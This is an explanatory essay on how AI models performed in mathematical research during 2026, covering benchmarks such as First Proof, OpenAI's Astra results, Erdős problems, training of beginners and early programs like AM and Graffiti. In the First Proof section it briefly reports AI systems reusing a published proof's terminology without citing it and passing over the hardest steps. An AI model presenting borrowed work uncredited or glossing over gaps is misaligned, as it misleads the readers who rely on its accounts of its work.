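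Gowers says his own mathematical input was zero. He chose the problem and asked ChatGPT to go further, check some technical statements and write preprints. But Rajagopal had asked, through Gowers, whether small sets could imitate his geometric series, which gave the model a direction to pursue. Rajagopal was also the main judge of the proof. Few people were better qualified, though the verdict "almost certainly correct" gives less assurance than a full referee's report or a Lean proof.

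The bigger limitation is that one success doesn't show how often the AI succeeds. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about such evidence: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Gowers had also picked questions likely to be easy, in a field unusually focused on problems. He was unsure how far his experience would carry over to areas where people start from related ideas and see where they lead.

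### First Proof

A group of academic mathematicians set up First Proof to measure how often models succeed. They collect questions that arose in contributors' own research and whose solutions are still unpublished, so that models cannot look them up. In February 2026 they posted the first batch in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). It had ten questions, mostly lemmas from longer papers, whose proofs ran to about five pages or less. Anyone could try them, and nobody verified how much people had helped the models. OpenAI acknowledged in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems it had presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgement.

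The organisers ran the second and third batches themselves. They gave each system ten problems, 24 hours and no human help, and about thirty specialists graded the anonymous answers. In June a proof passed if it needed at most minor corrections. ProofCouncil, built by academics in Zurich, Aarhus and elsewhere, was the best system both times. It is a harness, which is software that calls models many times and has them check and improve the work.

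| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof allowed | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| ProofCouncil | 6 or 7 correct, about $3,200 | 9 correct, $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model without a harness | 4 or 5 correct, $117 | 7 correct, $36 |

The June scores come from Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, which gives ranges because some answers were borderline. First Proof (2026) reported that in October each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. By then OpenAI's model was GPT-6 Astra, whose answers cost less than four dollars each. Ten problems is a small sample, and the two sets were different, so some of the improvement could be luck.

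Other systems did much worse in October. One built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, solved no problems. Anthropic's harness, Siege, solved three problems and gave no answer to five, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Giving no answer was sensible where it had no proof, because the organisers had introduced negative marks for wrong answers.

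The June scores may understate how many ordinary lemmas a model can prove. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that they tried candidate problems on several models beforehand, in runs of up to 30 minutes, and that no model solved any of the ten they kept. They dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a published result. On the other hand, every First Proof problem has a short proof, and someone has already formulated the question. GPT-6 Astra solved only 3 per cent of the 68 open problems that Bloom selected, for interest and difficulty, from those posed by Paul Erdős.

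How long people took to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. Three specialists spent four to five weeks on a question about random heat flow, and one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees. Larry Guth of MIT spent about two weeks, at a third of his working time, on a question about stretching four-dimensional boxes, and no system made substantial progress on it. These are only two problems, but they suggest that METR's method of measuring software tasks by how long they take people would work less well for proofs.

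Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, offered a different explanation in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). She said the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature. The problem about paper Möbius bands fits this explanation. Richard Schwartz had recently published a proof of a closely related theorem, and three systems solved the problem by translating his proof into the new setting. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could do this fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Some of the solutions reused his terminology and even his labels without citing him. Referees also found that the systems often proved easy steps in great detail and skipped over the hardest ones.

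### A year in one mathematician's work

First Proof tests whether a model can prove a given statement, which is only part of a mathematician's day. Aaron Pixton, of the University of Michigan, has described the rest of it twice, a year apart. Pixton (2025), in *Large Language Models in Math*, found models helpful where he could easily check the output and unhelpful almost everywhere else. Pixton (2026), in *Large Language Models in Math*, went through much the same tasks again. (LaTeX is the typesetting system that mathematicians use.)

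| Task | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code to test examples | Saves a lot of time | Still does, and needs no more checking than his own code |
| Finding papers | Good at suggesting them, bad at summarising them | A quick starting point, but far from infallible |
| LaTeX and diagrams | Useful, with corrections | Can format all the slides for a talk from plain instructions |
| Explaining mathematics | Confused after a question or two | Still poor, but can clear up a point once he has read the paper |
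| Checking for mistakes | No use for finding errors in papers | Good at testing his own statements for a simple counterexample or standard proof |
| Proving things | Uncreative, and any line might be wrong | Rarely useful, apart from an occasional observation |

Models mainly changed how Pixton checked his work. He could now describe a statement he had reached and find out whether he was missing something simple, but he doubted that models had sped up his research by more than about 15 per cent. If a model completely takes over tasks that fill 13 per cent of a mathematician's week, the other 87 per cent still takes as long as before, so the work goes only about 1.15 times as fast (1/0.87). Pixton spends most of his time understanding the mathematics, and models had only just begun to help with that.

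This seems inconsistent with the First Proof scores. One reason is that Pixton often wants "a good formula for X" rather than a proof of a fixed statement. Another is the time it takes to read the answers. He once asked a model to prove something by a particular approach, and it returned a four-step argument. The first step contained a useful observation, but he spent days trying to repair the other three before replacing them with his own argument. Pixton presents all this as his personal experience at one point in time, and he wrote it before First Proof tested GPT-6 Astra, so his estimate may already be too low.

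### Two proofs three hours apart

Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes a 2026 case in which models helped far more. The problem was about unclonable encryption, which aims to encrypt a message so that an interceptor cannot split the ciphertext into two versions that both reveal the message once the key is known. It relies on the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Existing methods were either inefficient or secure only under certain assumptions.

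Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, heard the question at the same talk. Ragavan ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in two-hour stretches, checking its progress and redirecting it. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth, of UC Santa Barbara, put the same model into a harness that proposed solutions and criticised them. Both efforts produced proofs that an efficient method exists without those assumptions, and the researchers submitted their papers to arXiv three hours and 18 minutes apart. Ragavan had tried and failed to solve the problem a couple of years earlier. This time he went from first idea to paper in about two weeks.

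The model had less to invent than it first seemed. Just before posting, Ananth remembered seeing the encryption scheme somewhere. Anne Broadbent, of the University of Ottawa, and her collaborators had published essentially the same construction earlier that year. The new work was a proof that it was more secure than they had shown, which Broadbent said was, in hindsight, an obvious thing to look into. When a problem is that close to existing work, anyone with access to the model may be able to solve it, and two groups who start at the same time may well finish together.

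### What is routine in research

Part of research seems to be routine. Some of this work is clerical, such as writing code, typesetting and doing a first search of the literature. The rest is real mathematics: looking for a simple counterexample, adapting a known proof to a similar setting, replacing one part of a construction with a better one, or proving a lemma someone has already stated. Gowers points out that quite a lot of good published work consists of such mathematics.

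Routine mathematics is harder to hand over to AI than routine programming. Somebody has to find the lemma first, and Abouzaid and colleagues say that identifying the crucial ones takes significant effort. It is also hard to predict which lemmas will be routine, as Guth's problem showed. Checking the answers takes a lot of expert time, too. A test suite can run in minutes, whereas in October thirty experts met for two days to grade fewer than fifty proofs. Lean could remove much of that work, but only in areas where mathlib already has the definitions.

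### Learning to do research

Mathematics and software have both used their easier work to train beginners. In mathematics, a published question that nobody had answered made an ideal first project, because solving it was hugely encouraging even if it was not very hard. Gowers thinks supervisors can no longer rely on such problems. Beginners now have to prove something that a model cannot, although they can use a model too. According to *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026), models could already do the work of undergraduate summer projects in March, and some of what first- and second-year graduate students do.

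Rajagopal did his research at a summer programme for undergraduates in Duluth, Minnesota, and ChatGPT could not have found its proof in the same way without his work. If students stop getting projects like his, mathematics loses some useful results as well as the training the projects provide.

Most of the replies ask students to limit their use of AI. Pavel Etingof of MIT advises beginners to try a problem before asking a model, or to ask for hints first. In *Use of AI in mathematical research*, Etingof (2026) writes that using AI for the exercises a supervisor sets is like training for a marathon on a motorcycle. MIT PRIMES's *AI Use in Student Mathematical Research* tells students in its research programme to use AI only in ways that help them learn more mathematics. In October a group of researchers in symplectic geometry, a field that grew out of classical mechanics, published recommendations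 for doctoral students and their supervisors. In *No. 031*, Torres (2026) summarises the recommendations as requiring researchers to decide which questions matter and verify every AI-generated result themselves.

This is good advice, but it is hardest to follow for the people who need it most, because judging questions and checking proofs are among the skills a doctorate is supposed to teach. Etingof partly allows for this by telling students to ask an advisor before pursuing a question that a model suggests. The advice also conflicts with ambition, since a student who struggles with a problem for a month may be overtaken by someone who spends an afternoon with a model. Ragavan says his research methods have nothing to do with those he used two months earlier.

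Gowers gives a more practical reason for students to struggle with hard problems. He expects people who have solved such problems themselves to be better at solving problems with AI, because they have learned how problem-solving works. Very good coders similarly get more out of AI coding tools than weaker ones do. Students also benefit from AI, because a model can now work out how to generate examples, and write and test the code, at the start of a research project. That work could once have been a whole project.

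Programming offers an early indication of what may happen to junior posts. In 2025, economists at Stanford University found from US payroll records that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 per cent from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had continued to grow. AI may not be the only cause, because technology companies were also cutting back after a hiring boom. But the pattern is what we would expect if companies were using models for work they once gave to beginners.

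Broadbent sees the same possibility in her field, where the work that AI can feasibly do is what she would normally give to graduate students. Universities have a stronger reason than software companies to keep taking beginners, because training people is part of what universities do, but they still have to find problems for them to work on. A student who starts a doctorate in autumn 2026 will not finish before 2029, by which time Gowers expects mathematical research to be unrecognisable.

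## The ten open problems of August 2026: which kinds of problem models solve

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased internal version of its Astra model had solved ten problems much harder than those in First Proof. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, nobody had made progress on the main question in any of them for at least a decade.

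Some of the results are theorems about every object of a certain kind. Others give an object, or a family of objects, with a property that nobody had been able to find an example of.

| Problem | What Astra found | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing | A lower ceiling on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space | Theorem |
| Binary and spherical codes | Much lower ceilings on the size of error-correcting codes | Theorem |
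| Sofic groups | A group that is not sofic | Example |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | Infinitely many different groups that share one "fingerprint" | Counterexample |
| Arithmetic circuits | A higher minimum for the work needed to compute the permanent, a quantity defined from a square grid of numbers | Theorem |
| Quantum parallel repetition | The chance of winning many copies of a two-player quantum game at once falls exponentially | Theorem |
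| Closest vector problem | Even a rough approximate answer is hard to compute | Theorem |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | The largest volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is its only interior grid point | Theorem |
| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | They grow faster than exponentially | Example |
| Two conjectures about extremal graphs | Both are false | Counterexamples |

The general upper bound on how densely spheres can be packed had not improved since 1978, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. Connes's 1980 conjecture held that, for one rigid class of groups, an algebraic object built from a group identifies that group, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs a website tracking Erdős's problems, called the ten results "big news".

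People at OpenAI turned Astra's arguments into a 249-page manuscript with the model's help, and Astra then wrote a Lean proof of each result. OpenAI published the manuscript and the Lean proofs, but not the prompts. It also published an account of how Astra reached each proof. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, points out that a model reconstructed this account from reasoning that OpenAI has kept private.

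OpenAI put the cost of the computing "needed to find solutions to these problems" at roughly $2,000. SiliconANGLE took this as the total for all ten, which seems the natural reading, while Willison took it as the cost of each. Either way, the figure leaves out failed attempts. Senén Barro, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, compared this to winning the lottery and mentioning only the price of the winning ticket. The failures don't make the ten proofs any less correct, but they do affect what it would cost to solve an eleventh problem.

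At least one of the problems was also within reach of publicly available models. According to a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable both proved soon afterwards, in ordinary chats, that non-sofic groups exist. By then, whoever asked them knew that such groups exist and that the question was worth asking.

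### Multicolour Ramsey numbers

If every two points in a set are joined by a link in one of k colours, a large enough set must contain a triangle whose links all have the same colour. The Ramsey number R(3,3,...,3), with k threes, is the smallest number of points that guarantees such a triangle however the links are coloured. It is 6 for two colours and 17 for three.

*Multi-color Ramsey number for triangles* records that Erdős offered $100 for a proof of whether this number grows exponentially, meaning that each extra colour multiplies it by roughly a fixed factor, or faster than exponentially. He offered $250 for the exact factor.

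The problem can be restated in terms of triangle-free graphs, which are networks where no three points are all joined to one another. If a colouring has no one-coloured triangle, the links of each colour form such a graph, so one can ask instead how many triangle-free graphs it takes to cover all the links among n points. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) recalls working on this version long ago and describes two simple ways to cover the links.

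Suppose that n is 625. One way is to split the points into two groups and take every link between the groups. This graph has no triangles, because two corners of any triangle would be in the same group, and points in the same group aren't linked. To cover every link, at least one split must separate each pair of points. Nine splits can tell apart only 2^9 = 512 points, so this method needs ten graphs for 625 points.

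The other way is to split the points into five groups of 125 and arrange the groups in a ring. One graph takes all the links between neighbouring groups, and a second takes all the links between groups two places apart. Neither has a triangle, because no three groups in a ring of five are all neighbours, and no three are all two places apart. Together they cover every link between different groups. The links inside the groups remain, so each group splits the same way into five groups of 25, and so on down to single points. In each round, all the groups can share the same two new graphs. Since 625 = 5^4, there are four rounds, which makes eight graphs.

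With k graphs, the first method covers 2^k points and the second about 2.24^k. Better constructions had raised the factor above 3.17, but growth was still exponential. If the points of each graph can be divided into at most c groups with no links inside any group, then k graphs can cover at most c^k points, so such methods stay exponential. Faster growth requires triangle-free graphs that need more and more groups.

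Astra found a way to use such graphs. Steiner (2026), in *Multicolor Ramsey numbers of odd cycles are superexponential*, gives the result as

R(3,3,...,3) ≥ (c·k^(1/3) / log k)^k

for some fixed positive number c. The quantity in brackets grows with k, so the factor gained with each extra colour has no limit. In the covering version, the number of graphs needed for n points becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of log n. An old upper bound shows that the Ramsey number grows no faster than roughly k^k, so the truth lies between about k^(k/3) and k^k. The theorem doesn't improve the count for 625 points, because it doesn't specify c.

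Steiner, a mathematician at ETH Zürich, also explains the construction, which builds a large colouring in stages. Each stage copies the previous colouring many times and assigns each copy, called a block, some colours that it may not use inside. A link between two blocks always gets a colour that one of them may use inside and the other may not. A triangle of that colour cannot have its corners in three different blocks, because two of them would either both allow the colour or both forbid it. It also cannot have two corners in a block that forbids the colour.

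That leaves triangles with two corners in a block that allows the colour and one corner, v, in a block that forbids it. For each colour, every point has a label, and points joined by that colour always have different labels. The links between blocks are chosen so that all the points in the first block joined to v by that colour have the same label. No two of them can then be joined by that colour, so there is no such triangle.

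The rule for choosing those links comes from existing research on puzzles in which people guess the colour of their own hats. On 4 August Steiner posted a proof that extends the result from triangles to longer loops with an odd number of links. He credits the proof entirely to ChatGPT 5.6.

### The non-sofic group and the Jacobian conjecture

A group is, roughly, a collection of moves that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if shuffles of a finite deck of cards can imitate it as closely as one likes. The whole numbers under addition are sofic. The number n corresponds to moving n cards from the top of the deck to the bottom, so moving two cards and then three has the same effect as moving five, just as 2 + 3 = 5. In a 52-card deck, the imitation fails at 52 because moving 52 cards has the same effect as moving none, but a bigger deck postpones this. In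 more complicated groups, the shuffles may put some cards in the wrong place, as long as a better choice of deck and shuffles can make the share of misplaced cards as small as one likes.

The geometer Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea of sofic groups in 1999. Astra constructed a group that is not sofic. Until then, nobody had found one, and nobody could prove that all groups are sofic. The result also needed a long proof that no shuffles of a deck, whatever its size, can imitate the group closely enough.

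The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is much easier to check. A polynomial map turns a short list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and another undoes it by turning (x, y) into (x − y², y). The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches space near each point. If a polynomial map can be undone by another, its determinant must be the same non-zero number everywhere (1 in the example). The conjecture was that, conversely, any polynomial map with a constant non-zero determinant can be undone by another polynomial map.

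Adamczewski and Bloom note that on 19 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions and said he had found it with Claude Fable 5. A computer can check such a map with routine algebra, by computing its determinant and confirming that it sends two different points to the same place and so has no inverse. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) attributes the discovery to a mix of trained intuition and extensive computer search. The two-dimensional case is still open, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that this is the case experts mostly care about.

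Some problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check, a difference Adamczewski and Bloom call a generator–verifier gap. A model can make thousands of attempts at such a problem, and nobody has to read the failures. A programmer with a good test suite is in much the same position. But most open problems require a proof of a general statement, so there is no object to test. Even when there is an object to find, the check cannot show that no solution exists. FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of such searches, estimates that between 10 and 40 per cent of its problems have no solution of the required kind.

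### Are models especially good at counterexamples?

When Gowers published his post on 12 August, nearly all the most famous results by language models were examples or counterexamples, including the Ramsey colouring, the non-sofic group, the Jacobian map and the disproof in May of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Gowers found it surprisingly difficult to say precisely what it would mean for models to have a special talent for counterexamples, as these results might suggest.

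The obvious definition of a counterexample, an object that disproves a statement of the form "every object of this type has this property", is too broad. Ivan Vinogradov proved that there is a number N such that every odd number above N is a sum of three primes. Technically, any such N is a counterexample to the claim that no such number exists, but nobody thinks of his theorem this way, because the hard part was finding the three primes.

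Efim Gluskin's 1981 result has almost the same logical form, yet everyone would call it an example. It says that in any number of dimensions there are two ways of measuring length that differ about as much as possible. The hard part was finding the two, which Gluskin did by choosing them at random. Logical form alone can't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't show which part of the problem was hard.

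People also call an example a counterexample only if it contradicts something they believed. Gowers doubts that many experts were confident that all groups are sofic, so he prefers to call Astra's group the first known example of a non-sofic group. He had weakly expected the Ramsey result. Proofs of general theorems also involve many small searches, such as looking for a stronger statement that makes an induction work, so a talent for finding things should help with theorems too.

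Gowers suggests that models do well on problems where the best method is to try many fairly ordinary ideas until one works, because they can draw on a huge amount of standard mathematics and work very fast. Some examples can be found this way, by testing familiar objects, choosing an object at random, or building one bit by bit to meet a series of easy requirements. This approach is less useful when one has to make a guess, work out why it failed and improve it, because that requires a sense of whether the work is getting anywhere, which Gowers calls "nose".

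Some invented numbers show why it might matter. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with ten plausible choices at each. That makes 10^20 routes, too many for any computer to try. A mathematician who can rule out eight of the ten choices at every step has only 2^20 routes left, or about a million. But if the proof takes six steps, there are only a million routes in total, and a fast enough model can try them all.

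Gowers admits his evidence is not scientific. He noticed that experts were often amazed by a model's solution, then decided on a closer look that a specialist given the right small hint could have found it. The Ramsey proof partly fits this description, since it combines a known lemma about hats with a recursive construction. But much of human mathematics also looks easy once someone supplies the hint, and choosing the right hint can be most of the work.

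He also drew on his own conversations with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro. Its replies often included a claim to have reduced his problem to a narrower one, which sounded promising "until it has happened five times" with no obvious progress. He thinks models may be slow to learn this kind of judgement because published proofs leave out the dead ends. He would accept that they had it if one produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, a question about large sets of points with no three in a line. That solution greatly improved on all earlier bounds, using a method completely unlike anything he had thought of trying.

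### The proofs since August

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more papers, in 372 groups, after giving a newer internal model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer counted only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results (21 per cent) in *On mass-produced math* (2026). In November AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns infinitely many numbers and so could not be established by a single example. Models are therefore poorly described as having a special talent for counterexamples. Even in August, six of the ten results were theorems, although the best-known results were not.

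Gowers's own explanation is harder to judge. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues estimate that each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). That rules out thousands of agents searching in parallel. But 20 million tokens is around 15 million words, so even one agent can try far more ideas than a person could.

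The 68 Erdős problems that Bloom chose for a benchmark are a better test, because he expected that solving one would probably take important new ideas. GPT-6 Astra had solved only 3 per cent of them, but by 29 October people and models had solved 17. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, attributes many of those solutions to OpenAI's October release. If Bloom was right, models were already doing more than trying ordinary ideas. But he had also warned that some of the problems might have surprisingly simple solutions, and experts need time to tell which ones do.

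Mathematicians sometimes misjudge which approaches are worth trying. Erdős's Problem 1196, from 1966, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that people who had tried the problem began by restating it in terms of probability. ChatGPT, prompted by Liam Price, an amateur with no formal training in mathematics, worked with the whole numbers directly and found a proof whose strategy surprised specialists. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford compared it to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention". A model that rules out fewer ideas will waste more time on ones that fail, but it will also try some that people have wrongly dismissed.

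### How often models fail

Most of what anyone knows about failed attempts comes from Bloom's website. When Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* appeared, the site listed 565 solved and 652 open problems. But a problem could be marked as open only because Bloom had not come across its solution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but it had found the solutions in published papers. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

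Others made the same mistake. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with Price, posted an AI proof of Problem 333 as the first of its kind. Within hours someone pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. Problem 397 had appeared in a 2012 contest to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Early in 2026, a database of AI attempts on the Erdős problems showed a success rate of one or two per cent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Researchers have since reported several larger or more careful trials, but the problems differ too much in difficulty for the success rates to show a trend.

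| Trial | Problems tried | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 Erdős problems marked as open | 4 or 5 (under 1%) |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 Erdős statements in Lean | 9 (2.5%) |
| Epoch AI, September 2026, GPT-6 Astra | 68 hard Erdős problems | 3% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 problems from many fields | 372, including partial results (9%) |

In DeepMind's January trial, the team counted 13 of the 700 problems as addressed, but for most of these the model had found an old solution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five of the solutions as apparently new, and Quanta Magazine counts four. In the May trial, Lean checked every proof, but Adamczewski and Bloom judge that the nine statements fully settled only four of Erdős's problems beyond doubt. Some covered only part of a problem or a variant of it, and the wording of another was open to interpretation.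 Code can likewise pass its tests without doing quite what the customer wanted.

OpenAI says it fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems in its October release, or about 6 per cent of the 4,000 it tried. Within four days of the release, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Only 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed the Lean statements matched the original problems.

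A failure rate above 90 per cent, hopeless in a human employee, matters much less when attempts are cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate that the computing for each successful result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. There were nearly ten failures for every success, so if each failure cost about the same, the full cost was perhaps $1,100 to $11,000 per result. Even the higher figure would pay for only a month or two of a junior researcher's time. This works well when Lean can reject the failures, but otherwise an expert has to spend time on every plausible one. Bloom says that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or ever will read.

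Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. In software this rarely matters, because a company that needs a working program is no worse off if someone has already written a similar one. In mathematics, credit depends on being first, so someone has to search the literature, and models are good at that too. *From Solvers to Research* records that by July 2026 AI had contributed about 60 apparently new solutions to Erdős problems without significant human help, and about 80 searches for earlier work.

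## Choosing problems: what mathematical taste is and whether machines have it

The models that solved Erdős problems answered questions Erdős had already asked. Mathematicians use "taste" to mean the judgement behind good questions, as well as several related judgements. A machine could be good at some of these judgements and bad at others.

### What taste includes

Tao's 2007 essay *What is good mathematics?* tells a story in which most of them appear. Bartel van der Waerden had proved that if one colours the whole numbers with finitely many colours, some colour contains evenly spaced sequences (such as 5, 11, 17, 23) of any length. But his proof gave enormous estimates of how far one must count to find them. Erdős and Pál Turán had the good taste, as Tao puts it, to pursue better estimates. This led them to the bolder conjecture that any set containing a positive share of the whole numbers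 contains evenly spaced sequences of every length.

Felix Behrend then constructed a fairly dense set with no three evenly spaced numbers. The set was too sparse to refute the conjecture, but it showed that a whole class of simple methods could not prove it. Endre Szemerédi eventually found a very intricate proof. One part of it, a lemma about approximating enormous networks by simple ones, became famous in its own right because it had so many uses elsewhere.

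Hillel Furstenberg looked for a completely different proof of Szemerédi's theorem after it had already been proved. Mathematicians then used his method to prove many related theorems, some of which still had no elementary proof when Tao was writing. His search would have been a waste of time if mathematicians had only wanted to know that Szemerédi's theorem was true.

So taste includes choosing a question, dropping an approach, recognising which result matters and choosing definitions. Defining 1 as a prime number would not be false, for instance, but 6 would then have two prime factorizations, 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3, and the theorem that every number has only one would need an awkward exception.

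In *The Mathematician* (1947), John von Neumann called the criteria mathematicians use to choose problems "mainly aesthetical". Theoretical physicists usually have to resolve a conflict between theory and experiment, whereas a mathematician who gets stuck is free to work on something else. Von Neumann's ideal problem was easy to state but very hard to make progress on until a surprising twist made part of it easy. He also thought this freedom was dangerous, because a subject far from its practical origins could break up into "a multitude of insignificant branches" unless neighbouring subjects or people with exceptionally good taste guided its development.

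Tao lists 21 qualities that good mathematics can have, with no obvious way to rank them. He thinks that what a field needs most depends on its current state. Many of the qualities are hard to measure except in hindsight. But he observes that good mathematics of one kind tends to lead to good mathematics of other kinds. A machine could therefore learn taste from what mathematicians find beautiful now, or from what later turned out to be fruitful.

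### AM

AM, an early program that Douglas Lenat built for his doctorate at Stanford in 1976, chose its own questions by following written rules. It defined concepts, collected examples and made conjectures, but it could not prove anything. Lenat's *AM article for AI Handbook* (1979) explains how the program decided what to do next.

AM started with 115 basic concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 rules of thumb. One rule was that if a concept had very few examples, AM should generalise it, because a slightly less restrictive concept might be more interesting. Every rule that proposed a task had to attach a reason. AM combined the reasons for each task into a numerical rating, and always worked on the task with the highest rating. Each concept also had a score, which went up when the concept appeared in an unexpected pattern.

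In one run, after AM had defined the divisors of a number, a rule about extreme cases led it to look for numbers with very few divisors. Every number it checked had at least one, and only the number 1 had exactly one. It found 24 numbers with two divisors and 11 with three, such as 49, whose divisors are 1, 7 and 49. All 11 were perfect squares. AM took their square roots, found that each root had exactly two divisors, and raised the scores of both concepts. The person watching then told it to rename the numbers with two divisors "Primes".

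Within a couple of hours AM had defined about 300 concepts, half of them well known. It had also conjectured that every number factorizes into primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. When Lenat made AM alternate between the highest-rated task and a random one, it slowed by only a factor of two, but it no longer looked like a rational researcher.

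AM then stopped making discoveries. It could invent new concepts but not new rules for judging them, and its original rules became less useful as the concepts moved further from sets. It never mastered remainders or exponents, so it got no further in number theory. Lenat tried to fix this in a later program, Eurisko, which treated the rules as concepts it could change. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, wrote that AM's promise was not borne out and that no generation of "automated super-mathematicians" appeared.

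Lenat had suggested collecting such rules by working backwards from known discoveries. He insisted that each rule was general, and the ones that led to unique factorization also led to Goldbach's conjecture. But Lenat already knew number theory when he wrote them, so much of AM's taste came from him.

### Graffiti

Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote his program Graffiti in the mid-1980s for the narrower job of making conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points and links. It compared numbers that describe a graph, such as its number of links, and looked for inequalities that held for every graph in its database.

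Graffiti produced far too many conjectures. Hao Wang had the same trouble in the 1950s with a program that generated theorems of logic. After a few hours it had printed so many that he did not try to analyse them. In a passage quoted in DeLaVina's *Some History of the Development of Graffiti*, Fajtlowicz explains that more than half of Graffiti consisted of rules for deleting statements that were true but dull. One rule rejected a conjecture about graphs without triangles if it also held for all graphs. Another favoured inequalities between quantities of different types, since a relation between the largest and smallest numbers of links at a point is no surprise.

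In the 1990s Fajtlowicz introduced a better filter, the Dalmatian heuristic. The program keeps a conjecture only if it is true of every stored example and, for at least one example, gives a sharper estimate than any conjecture already kept. *Automated Conjecturing I* (Larson and Van Cleemput, 2015) illustrates this with the number of primes up to x. The program stores only the examples 5 and 16, and looks for formulas that never exceed the true count.

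| Formula | x = 5 (3 primes) | x = 16 (6 primes) | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the digits | 5 | 7 | Rejects it as too large |
| Number of different prime factors | 1 | 1 | Keeps it |
| Number of divisors | 2 | 5 | Keeps it and drops the previous one |
| Prime factors plus divisors | 3 | 6 | Keeps it and drops the previous one |

The last formula is exact for both examples, so no other could improve on it and the program stops. But the conjecture is false for the number 6, which has two prime factors and four divisors, a total of six, while there are only three primes up to 6. A person who spots this can add 6 to the examples and run the program again.

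Mathematicians took Graffiti's conjectures seriously. One of the best known, which predates the Dalmatian version, is that in any connected graph the average distance between two points is at most the size of the largest set of points with no links among them. In a row of four points, for example, the average distance is 1⅔ and the largest such set has two points. Fan Chung proved the conjecture, and Erdős, Michael Saks and Vera Sós proved a similar one. By DeLaVina's count, Graffiti had inspired about eighty papers by the early 2000s.

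Graffiti's filters could check whether a conjecture was new to the program and sharper than its others, but not whether anyone would care about it. For this reason, Larson and Van Cleemput recommend using such programs on quantities that mathematicians already want to estimate. Fajtlowicz also chose which conjectures to announce, and wrote that he held many back because "I can't estimate their value".

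### Conjecture machines and theory machines

According to Torres, Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, gave a talk in October 2026 that considered AI as a proof machine, a conjecture machine and a theory machine. Judging by the names, a proof machine needs people to supply the statement, a conjecture machine proposes the statement itself, and a theory machine would also supply new definitions and ways of organising a subject.

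Models are already very good proof machines, which makes the other two more valuable. *PatternMiner* (2026) borrows Tao's description of a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance" and argues that good conjectures are becoming the scarce part. Its system trains a small neural network on examples of some mathematical object. A language model then examines what the network has learned, turns it into a conjecture and tries to prove it. PatternMiner made and proved conjectures related to four problems, and proved an inequality that settled two conjectures published by other researchers. The inequality is its clearest success, because somebody already wanted the answer. It is too early to know whether mathematicians will take up PatternMiner's own conjectures as they did Graffiti's.

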